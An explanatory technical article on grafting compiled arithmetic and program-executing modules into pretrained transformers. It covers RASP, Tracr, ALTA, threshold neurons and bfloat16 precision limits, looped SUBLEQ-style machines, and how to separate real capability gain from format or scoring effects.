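# Grafting compiled symbolic modules into pretrained language models and measuring real capability gain

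## What a grafted module is and what counts as a new capability

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on large amounts of writing, adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Models learn arithmetic as a by-product of this training, but small models learn it badly. Column addition takes only a few lines of code and works on numbers of any length, and with some effort a programmer can translate that code into weights like those in a language model. Since at least 2023, researchers have been inserting such hand-derived networks into models trained on text, hoping that the model will keep its command of language and gain a procedure that does not make mistakes. It is hard to establish whether the model has gained one, because researchers cannot tell from a correct answer alone which part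 of the system produced it.

### The parts of a transformer, and an adder inside one

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or groups of digits. Leaving spaces aside, "347 + 215 =" is eight tokens in a model that splits numbers into single digits, and four in a model with one token for every number up to 999. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

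A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Its MLP neurons (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work at one position at a time, each responding to some pattern in the vector. Neither part replaces the vector; both add to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads contribute, and m(l) is what the neurons contribute. The running sum h(l) is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the model appends the token with the highest logit to the input and runs the whole computation, called a forward pass, again.

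The model's components communicate by adding their outputs to the residual stream, so a new component can be added without changing the old ones. It has to read from the stream and add its result back.

A small pretrained model, called the host model, might get 347 + 215 wrong. A programmer can write a program for column addition and derive from it the weights of a compiled module, a set of attention heads and neurons that carry out the program's steps. The heads fetch the digits in pairs, 7 with 5, 4 with 1, and 3 with 2. The neurons compute the carries. 7 + 5 is 12, so a one carries to the tens, and 4 + 1 + 1 is 6, so nothing carries to the hundreds. The module must finish these steps before the model writes the first digit of the answer, because the model writes 562 from left to right while carries move from right to left. The module then adds a vector to the residual stream that raises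 the logit of "5", and does the same for "6" and "2" at the next two positions.

The graft consists of the module and the connections that join it to the host. It includes a gate, which is a number computed from the stream and multiplied by the module's output. The gate is nonzero when the text contains a sum and zero when the text is a recipe, so on the recipe the host computes what it would without the graft.

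*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an adder of roughly this design. An AI coding agent wrote it into Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, as 330 neurons and 90 attention heads spread over six layers. Other grafts sit beside the host model. *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) joins complete compiled networks to a language model, and a gate selects whether the language model or one of the compiled networks supplies each token. In the paper's example, the language model alone may answer 364425 − 216582 with 148843, which is wrong in one digit, while the subtraction network supplies the correct answer, 147843.

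The ordinary way to improve a model at a task is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on examples of that task. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of it. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product corrects it. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gives the formula with a gate g attached:

y = xW + g · s · (xAᵀ)Bᵀ

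where x is the layer's input, y its output and s a fixed scale. At g = 0 the correction vanishes. The switch has a practical purpose: an early version of Mohsenvand's arithmetic adapter lowered the host's accuracy on a test of instruction-following by 16.4 points. A LoRA learns its numbers from examples, so it is not a compiled module. In research on grafting it mostly serves as the comparison, showing what plain training on the same material would have achieved.

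### How a pretrained model does sums unaided

Language models learn to add without anyone programming addition into them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three models of six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. Accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 98.0%, and all three models did worse on larger values. The models represent each number as a position on a straight line and on several circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Adding on this circle is like turning a dial, where moving 5 steps on from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) bring both numbers to the final position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When Kantamneni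 and Tegmark replaced the real activations with their fitted line and circles, the models recovered the right answer almost as well. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' positions on the circles into the position of the sum.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described much the same kind of model as a "bag of heuristics". Its running example is 226 − 68. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the logits of those results. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an operand in a certain range or with a certain remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect favors 158. Silencing all neurons of one heuristic cut accuracy on the problems it covered by 29 points on average, from about 95%. On problems the model got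 wrong, there were still enough relevant neurons, but their combined effect on the right answer's logit was slightly weaker than on problems it got right.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a number's remainder after division by ten is using a heuristic, but it is also reading a position on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that their method may be one of several working together. Both teams studied single-token answers produced in one forward pass, and neither found anything like a column-by-column loop that could continue for twenty digits.

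### Why accuracy falls as numbers grow

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models on random sums of up to 100 digits. The accuracy of every model without code execution fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error made up at least 55.6% of each model's mistakes, and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. In the other, it mishandles a borderline column, carrying from one that sums to 9 or failing to carry from one that sums to 10. Errors on borderline columns look largely independent of each other, so a model that errs on each with probability p gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is borderline, so a model that handles 99% of them correctly would still fail on about one 75-digit sum in seven.

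Tokenization is another source of error. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, which leaves a shorter group at the end unless the number of digits is a multiple of three. Its accuracy was visibly higher when there was no shorter group.

Multiplication deteriorates faster because, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, the number of digit products grows with the square of the length. The carries also grow, whereas in adding two numbers no column carries more than 1. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds 81 + 81 and a carry of 8 from the units, then carries 17. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had small open models answer 16,991 multiplication problems immediately, without writing out steps. Qwen3.5-2B was right on 66.6% of products of one- and two-digit numbers and on 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit ones. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on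 average, and when the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time. The model seems to preserve the approximate size and parity of the result even when it gets the exact digit wrong.

Model size affects both how often models fail at multiplication and the kind of errors they make. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that in the Qwen2.5 family, small models do best on products that occur in ordinary text, which suggests they rely on memory. Large models more often miss by a multiple of ten, an error people also make in long multiplication.

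Chain of thought is the most effective remedy that leaves the weights unchanged. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes input for the next pass, so one long calculation becomes many short ones. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its maximal reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimal one, judged on the first 15 significant digits. The short calculations still have to be correct, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes, and weak models often get them wrong.

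The largest language models now have almost no trouble with long multiplication. Mohsenvand tested ten models, large and small, on 220 problems fixed in advance, allowing up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product of numbers up to 20 digits right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Qwen3.5-27B solved 121 of the 220 problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 when answering directly and 3 with chain of thought. Mohsenvand ran the comparison to promote a rival system, but this hardly affects how the other models rank. Grafting experiments use host models from the small end of this range, so a "new capability" in them is new to the host but seldom new to language models in general.

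### Four explanations of a correct answer

Suppose that after grafting, the small model answers 562 where it used to fail. The host may already have been able to solve the problem with a better prompt or room to write out the columns. Rivadeneira Quintero tested for this before any grafting. On a puzzle about chains of people who lie or tell the truth, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.8% when it had to answer at once, barely above guessing, and 83.6% when the prompt explained the algorithm and left room for steps. A module that raises the immediate-answer score to 100% saves the host a lot of writing but adds much less to what it can do.

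The module may instead compute the sum itself, which is what builders of compiled modules want. It takes in the digits and resolves the carries in the new neurons, and no other part of the system held the answer, 562, beforehand.

The module may instead pass on an answer produced elsewhere, such as by outside code. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro execute code, short Python scripts usually did the addition, and the remaining errors came from sums where the model skipped the tool or miscopied its result. The answer may also come from the host model itself, which is easier to overlook. Nikankin and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the correct answer from Llama3-8B's final position from layer 16 of 32 onwards. A module inserted at layer 20 could read that answer, amplify it and appear to have done the addition.

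The remaining possibility is that the module changes only the answer's format. The host may have been producing "The answer is 562", or 562 followed by an invented problem, or a correct calculation that ran past the token limit. A scorer that accepts only the bare number marks all of these wrong. Any component that makes the host print the number and stop will raise the score without adding a new capability.

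Capability gain here means correct answers to problems that the unmodified host cannot solve, even with good prompting, room to reason and lenient scoring. Format gain means a higher score because the model presents, ends or submits its answers the way the scoring requires, with no new computation. When outside code computes the answer and the model only relays it, the whole system can gain capability, but the gain comes from the code.

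The conditions on the host are hard to meet. Rivadeneira Quintero counts long multiplication as absent from Qwen2.5-1.5B because chain of thought solved only 0.3% of the longer problems. But 59% of all its chain-of-thought answers hit a limit of 2,048 tokens, and a calculation that was cut off is weak evidence of whether the host could have finished it. A higher limit might not have helped, since Qwen3.5-0.8B had sixteen times as many tokens in Mohsenvand's comparison and did worse with written steps than without them.

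A benchmark score cannot distinguish between the four explanations, because the scorer only compares strings, and 562 is the same string whatever produced it. Averaging over subtasks also hides where a gain came from. Rivadeneira Quintero grafted modules for six subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, into Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the model's average over 24 subtasks rose from 19.95 to 41.05. The preprint's baseline accuracies allow a rough division of that rise. Perfect modules would have added 21.4 points, with 12.5 from three object-tracking subtasks where the host model stayed near chance under every prompt and 8.9 from the other three, where it did not. Letting the unmodified host write out its reasoning would have gained nearly 5 of those 8.9 points.

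An error in the answer key can also change a score. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal web page of multiplication tests, reported in June 2026 that three new models had solved every problem, whereas in May 2025 no model had solved the hardest one, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The same update corrected the expected answer to that problem, which the software had rounded in the earlier run. A model that multiplied correctly in 2025 could therefore have been marked wrong, and nobody reran the older models to check. Showing that a gain comes from a module's computation rather than from something else requires testing the model on new and longer problems, comparing it with a model that has the same output format but no module, and removing or deliberately corrupting the module's rule.

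## How a program is turned into transformer weights

A Python program can loop for as long as it needs and look up any value in memory, but a transformer has only the heads and neurons of a fixed number of layers. Researchers who compile programs into weights therefore start from small languages in which every instruction is something a layer can do. A variable becomes a direction in the residual stream. An instruction that moves a value between positions in the text becomes an attention head, and an instruction that calculates with the values at one position becomes a group of MLP neurons.

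### RASP, a language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the best-known of these languages, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per input token. The two built-in sequences are "tokens", which holds the input, and "indices", which numbers the positions from 0. Elementwise operations compute a new sequence position by position. Only one pair of operations, select and aggregate, moves information between positions. Select compares two sequences and marks, for each position, which positions it should read. Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions, or copies the value if only one position is marked.

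Two lines in the style of RASP are enough to add up the columns of "478+325=", with one token per character:

left = aggregate(select(indices, indices − 4, ==), tokens)

column = left + tokens

The 5 is at position 6, so the first line looks up position 2, which holds the 8. The second line adds them and gets 13. At positions 5 and 4, the same two lines give 2 + 7 = 9 and 3 + 4 = 7, and the program ignores the results everywhere else. The distance of 4 is right only for two three-digit numbers. For two n-digit numbers, the distance is n + 1, which a longer program could compute from the position of the plus sign.

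RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat a layer an arbitrary number of times. Whether one position reads from another can depend only on the values at those two positions. Weiss and colleagues point out that RASP is also useless for anything people cannot write down as an algorithm, such as a good language model.

The 2021 paper translated each program into an architecture, meaning a number of layers and heads, but left the weights out of scope. To check these sizes, Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the predicted size on the same tasks, and most reached 99.5% accuracy or more. The program for reversing a sequence needs two layers, and average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% when they removed one. Sorting still reached 99.0% with one layer fewer, apparently because the trained network had found a shortcut that works for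 a small alphabet. A RASP program therefore shows how many layers are enough for a task, though a trained network may need fewer.

In the original RASP, every position can read every other, but in the language models used as hosts, a position can read only itself and earlier positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a causal version of RASP with the same restriction, and the last value of the output sequence is the prediction of the next token. For addition, the two lines above still work, because each digit of the second number reads from the first number, which comes earlier. But the carry into the tens depends on the units, which come later, so the module cannot compute it at the tens digit. It has to compute the carry at the equals sign, where every digit is visible.

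### Variables, heads and neurons as matrices

The step from instructions to numbers is easiest to follow in TLang, a low-level language that Rousell proposes in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* as a more realistic alternative to RASP. Each variable gets a direction v of length 1 in the residual stream, normally at right angles to the directions of all other variables, so that writing one variable leaves the others unchanged. To read the variable, the model takes the dot product of v with the stream. To write the value x, it adds x times v. A compiler can store a digit as a length along one direction, or reserve ten directions and set one to 1 and the rest to 0. The second form, called one-hot, uses more directions but makes table lookups easy.

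An attention head needs one set of weights to decide where to read and another to decide what to copy. For the first, it computes a score for every pair of positions and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A compiler chooses the weights so that the selected positions score far above the rest and receive almost the whole share. For the second, the matrix

W = v_out · v_inᵀ

reads the variable along v_in at the source and writes its value along v_out at the destination.

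A neuron reads one combination of variables, subtracts a threshold t, replaces negative results with zero and writes the outcome along its output direction:

relu(v_in · h − t) · v_out, where relu(a) = max(0, a)

Here h is the residual stream at the neuron's position. Rousell's first example detects two names in a row. One variable is 1 if the current token is a name, and a head copies the previous token's value into a second variable. A neuron adds the two variables and subtracts 1, which gives 1 if both tokens are names and 0 otherwise. It writes the result to a variable indicating that another name should follow. To compile the neuron, Rousell's procedure puts v_in into a row of one weight matrix, −t into a list of constants called biases, and v_out into a column of a second matrix.

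### Tracr and ALTA

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first compiler from RASP to transformer weights. Its main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", which for the input "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then turns each select and aggregate pair into an attention head and each elementwise operation into MLP neurons, and assigns each piece to a layer after the ones it depends on. Finally, it gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices. The example compiles to a two-layer transformer with a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which 12 dimensions encode the input. One attention block and one MLP block do nothing because the program doesn't need them.

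Many programs need to count, but attention can only average. Lindner and colleagues have the head attend equally to the w positions to be counted and to a marker at the beginning of the text. The marker has the value 1 and the other positions have the value 0, so the average is 1/(1 + w), which an MLP converts back into w.

Tracr must be given the maximum input length and the set of possible tokens before compiling, because its MLPs for one-hot variables are lookup tables. A function of two variables needs an entry for every pair of values, so tables grow quickly. Each variable keeps its directions through all layers, even if the program uses it only once. The compiler does not accept selections joined by "and" or "or", so the programmer has to rewrite them. It also cannot express a calculation that makes some tokens slightly more likely than others, which is what much of a real language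 model does.

Lindner and colleagues wanted models they fully understood so they could test methods for analyzing neural networks, but one of their experiments also bears on grafting. They trained a projection that squeezed a compiled sorting program into a smaller residual stream, keeping all other weights fixed. The squeezed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. It had come to encode each token's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot code. So if a compiled module is trained at all after it is inserted, correct answers alone do not show that it still runs the original program.

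*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) adds the loops that RASP lacks. It compiles programs into transformers whose layers all have the same weights, so each layer runs one iteration of the loop, and a program can stop when a variable signals that it has finished. The paper's introductory example checks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In each layer, the first unfinished position takes the result from its left neighbor, flips it if its own digit is 1, and marks itself as finished. A string of N digits takes N − 1 layers.

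ALTA also replaces Tracr's full tables with lists of rules, such as "if the left neighbor is finished and this position is not, then ...", and needs neurons only for the rules. For SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network solves every example with fewer than 2,000 MLP neurons per layer.

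The ALTA program for addition handles numbers of any length and needs N + 2 layers if the longer number has N digits. Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled version on samples of 1 to 50 digits and found no errors. Ordinary training did not produce loops like these. On the odd-or-even task, transformers trained only on inputs and outputs failed once a string contained more ones than the training examples had. However, the loops use many layers, and the longest SCAN examples need up to 512. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28, so even if each step of ALTA's addition loop fit in one layer, the model could add numbers of at most 26 digits in one pass. Like Tracr, ALTA has little support for numerical calculation and none for probabilities.

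### The threshold step and the limits of bfloat16

Most of arithmetic with carries comes down to asking whether a number has reached a threshold. Two neurons can answer this exactly if the number z and the threshold t are integers:

[z ≥ t] = relu(z − t + 1) − relu(z − t)

The brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With t = 10 and z = 9, both terms are 0. With z = 10 the result is 1 − 0, and with z = 13 it is 4 − 3, so the result is 1 however far z is above the threshold. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) use this step throughout their compiled network and credit it to the compiler behind QwenPU, a processor built into layers added to a language model.

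The formula is mathematically exact, but language models usually store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. It can represent every integer up to 256, only even integers between 256 and 512, and only multiples of four between 512 and 1,024. Suppose t = 100 and z = 400. The first neuron should produce 301, which bfloat16 rounds to 300. The second produces 300, so the difference is 0 instead of 1. For z = 402, the neurons should produce 303 and 302, but 303 rounds to 304, so the difference is 2.

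A compiler can avoid this by limiting the range of a sum. If z lies between ℓ and u, the largest number in the formula is u − t + 1. A mirrored version, which tests whether z is below t, produces numbers up to t − ℓ. These maxima add up to u − ℓ + 1, so if u − ℓ is at most 511, they cannot both exceed 256 and at least one version is exact. Chawla and Dhiman designed their network around this bound, allowing each neuron in its second and third layers at most 500 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1.

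Other builders allow small numerical errors and prove limits on their size. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a calculator that compares approximate totals with thresholds halfway between integers, such as 9.5, so that any error below 0.5 is harmless. For totals up to 81, Sah derives a worst-case error of less than 0.15 in float32, the 32-bit format, and of 1.43 in bfloat16. In tests on 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the version for IBM's Granite 4.2 3B got 99.17% right in bfloat16 and all of them right when the compiled part ran in float32. A version for Qwen3.5-4B made no mistakes even in bfloat16, although the proof does not rule them out there because the worst-case error exceeds 0.5. Rivadeneira Quintero avoids most rounding by using 64-bit numbers for the parts that must be exact and rounding once, when those parts write to a 32-bit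 residual stream.

### An adder worked in full

The heads have fetched the digits of 478 + 325 in pairs, and the column sums, starting from the units, are s(0) = 13, s(1) = 9 and s(2) = 7. A column creates a carry if its sum is 10 or more. If its sum is exactly 9, it creates no carry but passes on an incoming one, because 9 + 1 = 10. If its sum is 8 or less, it stops any incoming carry. Neurons can test for both s ≥ 10 and s = 9 with the threshold step, since [s = 9] equals [s ≥ 9] − [s ≥ 10].

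| Column | Sum | Creates a carry | Passes one on | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 5 = 13 | yes | no | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 = 9 | no | yes | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 = 7 | no | no | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Writing c(i) for the carry into column i, with c(0) = 0, the whole procedure is

c(i+1) = [s(i) + c(i) ≥ 10]

digit(i) = s(i) + c(i) − 10 · c(i+1)

The units column carries into the tens, which makes the tens column carry into the hundreds, and the answer is 803. No number in the calculation is larger than 19, so bfloat16 is precise enough for sums of any length. The difficulty is depth, because each carry depends on the one before it, and a module that follows the formula literally needs another layer for every column.

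A shortcut finds all carries at once. Whether a carry enters a column depends only on what the columns below it add up to. The module can therefore add up all the lower column sums, with weights that fall by powers of ten, and test whether the total reaches 1:

T(i) = s(i−1)/10 + s(i−2)/100 + s(i−3)/1000 + ...

c(i) = [T(i) ≥ 1]

In 478 + 325, the hundreds position receives a carry because T = 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03, which equals (78 + 25)/100. The tens position also receives a carry, since T = 13/10 = 1.3, but the thousands position does not, since T = 0.7 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 0.803. No test depends on the result of another, so the number of layers no longer grows with the number of digits.

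The drawback is that T needs more precision than bfloat16 provides. In 1444 + 1555 = 2999, the three lower columns each sum to 9, so T for the thousands is 0.999 and there should be no carry. In 1445 + 1555 = 3000, T is exactly 1 and there should be a carry. But bfloat16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.999 is rounded to 1. T is then the same in both problems, and no threshold gets both right. With the threshold at 1, the module carries in both, and the thousands digit of the first answer comes out as 3 instead of 2.

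In general, if k columns in a row sum to 9 with nothing below them, T falls short of 1 by only 10⁻ᵏ. The number format decides how large k can be, even if the module rounds T just once:

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Longest run of 9s it can tell from a carry |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2 columns |
| float32 | 24 | 7 columns |
| float64 | 53 | 16 columns |

Multiplying T by a power of ten to make it an integer does not help, because the result can exceed the range in which the format represents every integer exactly. For three columns, the integer can reach 999 + 999 = 1,998, far more than the threshold step can handle in bfloat16.

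A compromise used in computer hardware is to merge columns into blocks. A block creates a carry if its upper half creates one, or if its upper half passes on a carry that its lower half creates. It passes on a carry from below only if both halves do. In 478 + 325, the tens and units together create a carry because the units create one and the tens pass it on. Each round doubles the block size, so 32 columns take five rounds, and all the numbers stay small.

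Limits of this kind also occur in modules that already work inside a language model. Rivadeneira Quintero's project produced ten adders, and the report on each one gives the longest run of 9s it can handle. Depending on the adder, a run of 9s five to eight columns long can make it fail. Random test problems rarely contain runs that long, so an adder with this flaw can still get a perfect score on them.

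### What compilation guarantees

Shaw and colleagues state that a transformer compiled from any valid ALTA program gives the same output as an interpreter that runs the program symbolically, "up to the limits of numerical approximation". This holds for any input that uses only the values and positions the programmer declared beforehand. A trained network has no such guarantee, since its developers can only test it on examples.

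The guarantee does not cover the program itself. If the programmer chose the powers-of-ten shortcut and tested it only on short numbers, the compiler will reproduce an adder that fails on long runs of 9s. Chawla and Dhiman define exactness to mean that the compiled network must generate the same characters as a fixed integer version of the small model it came from. That model writes children's stories, and the compiled network can be exact in this sense even if the stories are bad.

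Tracr and ALTA also produce complete transformers that only run their program, and both leave out normalization, the rescaling of the residual stream that pretrained models apply at every layer. Sah lists other assumptions of RASP and Tracr that current models violate, including biases in the MLP neurons and a fixed code for each position in the text. A module inside a host also has to share the host's residual stream. Training on text has left no direction of the stream unused, so the host's activity can disturb the module's variables unless the builder widens the stream. A standalone compiled adder receives digits in the form its program expects, but a host may receive an addition problem as "What do 478 and 325 come to?" If the host's vocabulary has a single token for 478, it supplies one vector where the adder needs three digits.

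## Looped transformers that run programs

A compiled adder that works column by column runs out of layers when the numbers are long. Since 2023, several builders have avoided this by running the same few layers repeatedly, and their networks can execute sorting programs, Sudoku solvers and simple games. None of these networks is attached to a language model, so we can learn a lot from them about what transformer layers can compute, but less about what a graft could add to a host model.

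### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

Each layer processes all positions in parallel, using what the previous layer left in the residual stream. A result that a neuron computes in layer 5 can feed another calculation only from layer 6 onwards. A longer input adds positions, which allows more parallel work but no more sequential steps. Suppose a program needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. If a layer can do one step, a 28-layer model completes 28 of them in a forward pass.

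Some long calculations have shortcuts. For example, a module can handle carries in fewer steps by merging columns into blocks. But Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) note in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* that shortcuts cannot exist for every step-by-step process unless classes of problems that computer scientists believe differ in difficulty are the same.

Running the layers repeatedly removes the limit, so the number of layers, and with it the number of weights, no longer has to grow with the program. Longer calculations still take more passes through the layers. A looped transformer feeds the vectors that leave the top layer back into the bottom layer, which carries over everything the layers computed. Alternatively, the model can write a trace, token by token, as in chain of thought. The new token is then the only route from the top layer back to the bottom one, although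 each layer can still look up what it received at earlier positions.

### A computer with one instruction

Giannou and colleagues built the weights of a looped transformer that executes one instruction per pass. They chose a machine with only a single kind of instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero":

mem[b] = mem[b] − mem[a]

if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c; otherwise go to the next instruction

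With enough memory, programs made only of SUBLEQ instructions can compute anything a computer can. Two such instructions can add two numbers by negating one and subtracting the result from the other. Suppose cell x holds 3, y holds 5 and z holds 0. Instruction 1, SUBLEQ(x, z, 2), leaves −3 in z. Instruction 2, SUBLEQ(z, y, 3), leaves 5 − (−3) = 8 in y.

The input is a grid of numbers with one column per location. The first columns are a scratchpad, the next ones hold the memory, and the rest hold the program. Every column except the first contains its own address in binary, with −1 in place of 0. The scratchpad contains the program counter, which is the address of the instruction to execute.

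To fetch that instruction, an attention head takes the dot product of the counter with every address. With three-digit addresses, the matching one scores 3 and any other scores at most 1, and the weights widen this gap as in other compiled heads. For the first instruction of the example, the whole cycle goes as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | A head copies SUBLEQ(x, z, 2) into the scratchpad | 1 |
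| Read | Two heads copy 3 from x and 0 from z | 1 |
| Subtract | Neurons flip the binary digits of 3, add 1 to get −3, and add that to 0 | 3 |
| Write | A head stores −3 in z | 1 |
| Branch | Neurons find that −3 ≤ 0 and set the counter to 2 | 3 |
| Clean up | Neurons round every entry back to its exact value | 1 |

The resulting grid has the same shape as the input, so it can serve as the input for the second instruction. The clean-up layer is necessary because attention never copies from one column alone, and the small errors this causes would otherwise accumulate. The layer works as long as each error stays below 0.5. A program ends with an instruction that always jumps to itself, so once the program reaches it, further passes change nothing.

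Giannou and colleagues also describe a more flexible machine in which each instruction can call any function from a fixed list, such as matrix multiplication. Thirteen layers are enough for it to invert a matrix approximately, or to train a small neural network by backpropagation, the standard method for computing how to adjust weights. Earlier work proved that transformers can imitate any computer in principle, but most of the proofs assumed very high or unlimited precision and gave little guidance on how to build a transformer for a particular task. Giannou and colleagues specify the weights explicitly, and the same weights work for every program because the program is part of the input.

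### Loom's 22 instructions

SUBLEQ programs are long and tedious to write. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the design to 22 instructions and reduces it to eight layers. The main idea is to turn every instruction into a subtraction. To add 1, the machine subtracts −1, and to copy a number, it subtracts 0 from it. The second layer prepares the two operands the instruction needs, and the fourth layer subtracts one from the other.

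Turkcan does the subtraction in one layer, using the same pairs of threshold neurons as compiled adders. Take the binary digit worth P, and let D be the difference between the two numbers when only this digit and the lower ones count. The digit of the result is

[D ≥ −P] + [D ≤ −1] + [D ≥ P] − 1

In 5 − 3, or 101 − 011 in binary, the digit worth two has P = 2 and D = 1 − 3 = −2. The first two conditions hold and the third does not, so the digit is 1. For the digit worth four, D = 2 and only the first condition holds, so the digit is 0. The units digit is also 0, so the result is 010, or 2. The machine finds all digits at once, without passing a borrow from column to column. Turkcan proves the formula and checks it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

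In the default version, the grid has 155 rows and 1,024 columns, with room for 928 instructions and 64 memory cells holding numbers from −128 to 127. Its size never changes, so each pass takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running. A compiler accepts a subset of C with loops, conditions and fixed-size arrays. Turkcan's examples include a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions, which needs a version with more memory cells. Another is a 3D shooting game of 531 instructions, which takes about 500 passes to advance by one tick. A pass takes about 10 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card, so a tick would take about five seconds. For interactive use, the project includes an ordinary interpreter that bypasses the transformer.

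Turkcan tested Loom against the same interpreter. Loom passed all 111 tests: 42 of single instructions, 19 of instructions that write to several places or whose attention heads might interfere, and 50 of compiled C programs running for up to 1,000 steps. These tests can expose wrong weights, but not a mistake that the interpreter and the transformer share. They also deliberately leave out some inputs. For example, an instruction that searches memory for a value returns a meaningless average of addresses if the value occurs twice, and the compiler does not check for this. Turkcan also ran the network on a programmable chip but reported only one test there, adding 1 to 5.

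### Percepta's growing trace

Both of these machines overwrite their memory on every pass, but a language model can only add tokens to the end of its text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents a computer that works under this restriction. Tzamos built it with colleagues at Percepta, an AI company, which announced it on March 11 in its blog, *Field Notes* (2026), as a transformer that runs "arbitrary C programs for millions of steps".

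The network has seven layers and a residual stream of 36 numbers. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that ordinary compilers can translate C into. The user supplies the compiled program as tokens, and the network writes out its execution. For 3 + 5, the program has four instructions: put 3 on a stack, put 5 on the stack, add the top two numbers, and output the result. The network writes 3, then 5, then 8, each followed by a token that records how the stack's height has changed. It then writes the output and a token for "halt". Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

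Since the trace cannot change, reading a variable means finding the place where the program last wrote to it. Tzamos does this with attention heads that compare only two numbers per position. If a token stores a value at address j, its key, the vector that other positions match against, is (2j, −j²). To look up address i, the head uses the query (i, 1), and the dot product is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

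The score is largest when j equals i. For address 5, a matching key scores 25 and the keys for addresses 4 and 6 score 24. Two writes to the same address would tie, so the interpreter also needs a way to prefer the later one. Precision is also a problem again, because the margin stays at 1 while the scores grow with the square of the address. At address 4,096, the score reaches 16.8 million, beyond which float32 can't represent every integer.

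The two-number keys make the lookup fast. An ordinary attention head compares its query with every earlier position, so the millionth token takes a million comparisons. A two-number key is a point on a plane, and a query is a direction. The best match is the point that lies furthest in that direction. This point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around the points. If the software keeps this outline sorted, it can find the point by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 20 steps for a million points. This is what Tzamos means by "exponentially faster". The shortcut requires the head to copy from the best match alone, whereas standard attention blends all positions.

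Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, or about 6,000 instructions per second at five tokens per instruction. The network solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Tzamos claims 100% accuracy on hard Sudokus, arguing that a correct solver guarantees a correct execution. The post supports this claim with demonstrations but gives no proof or table of test results.

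### Rebuilding the system from the description

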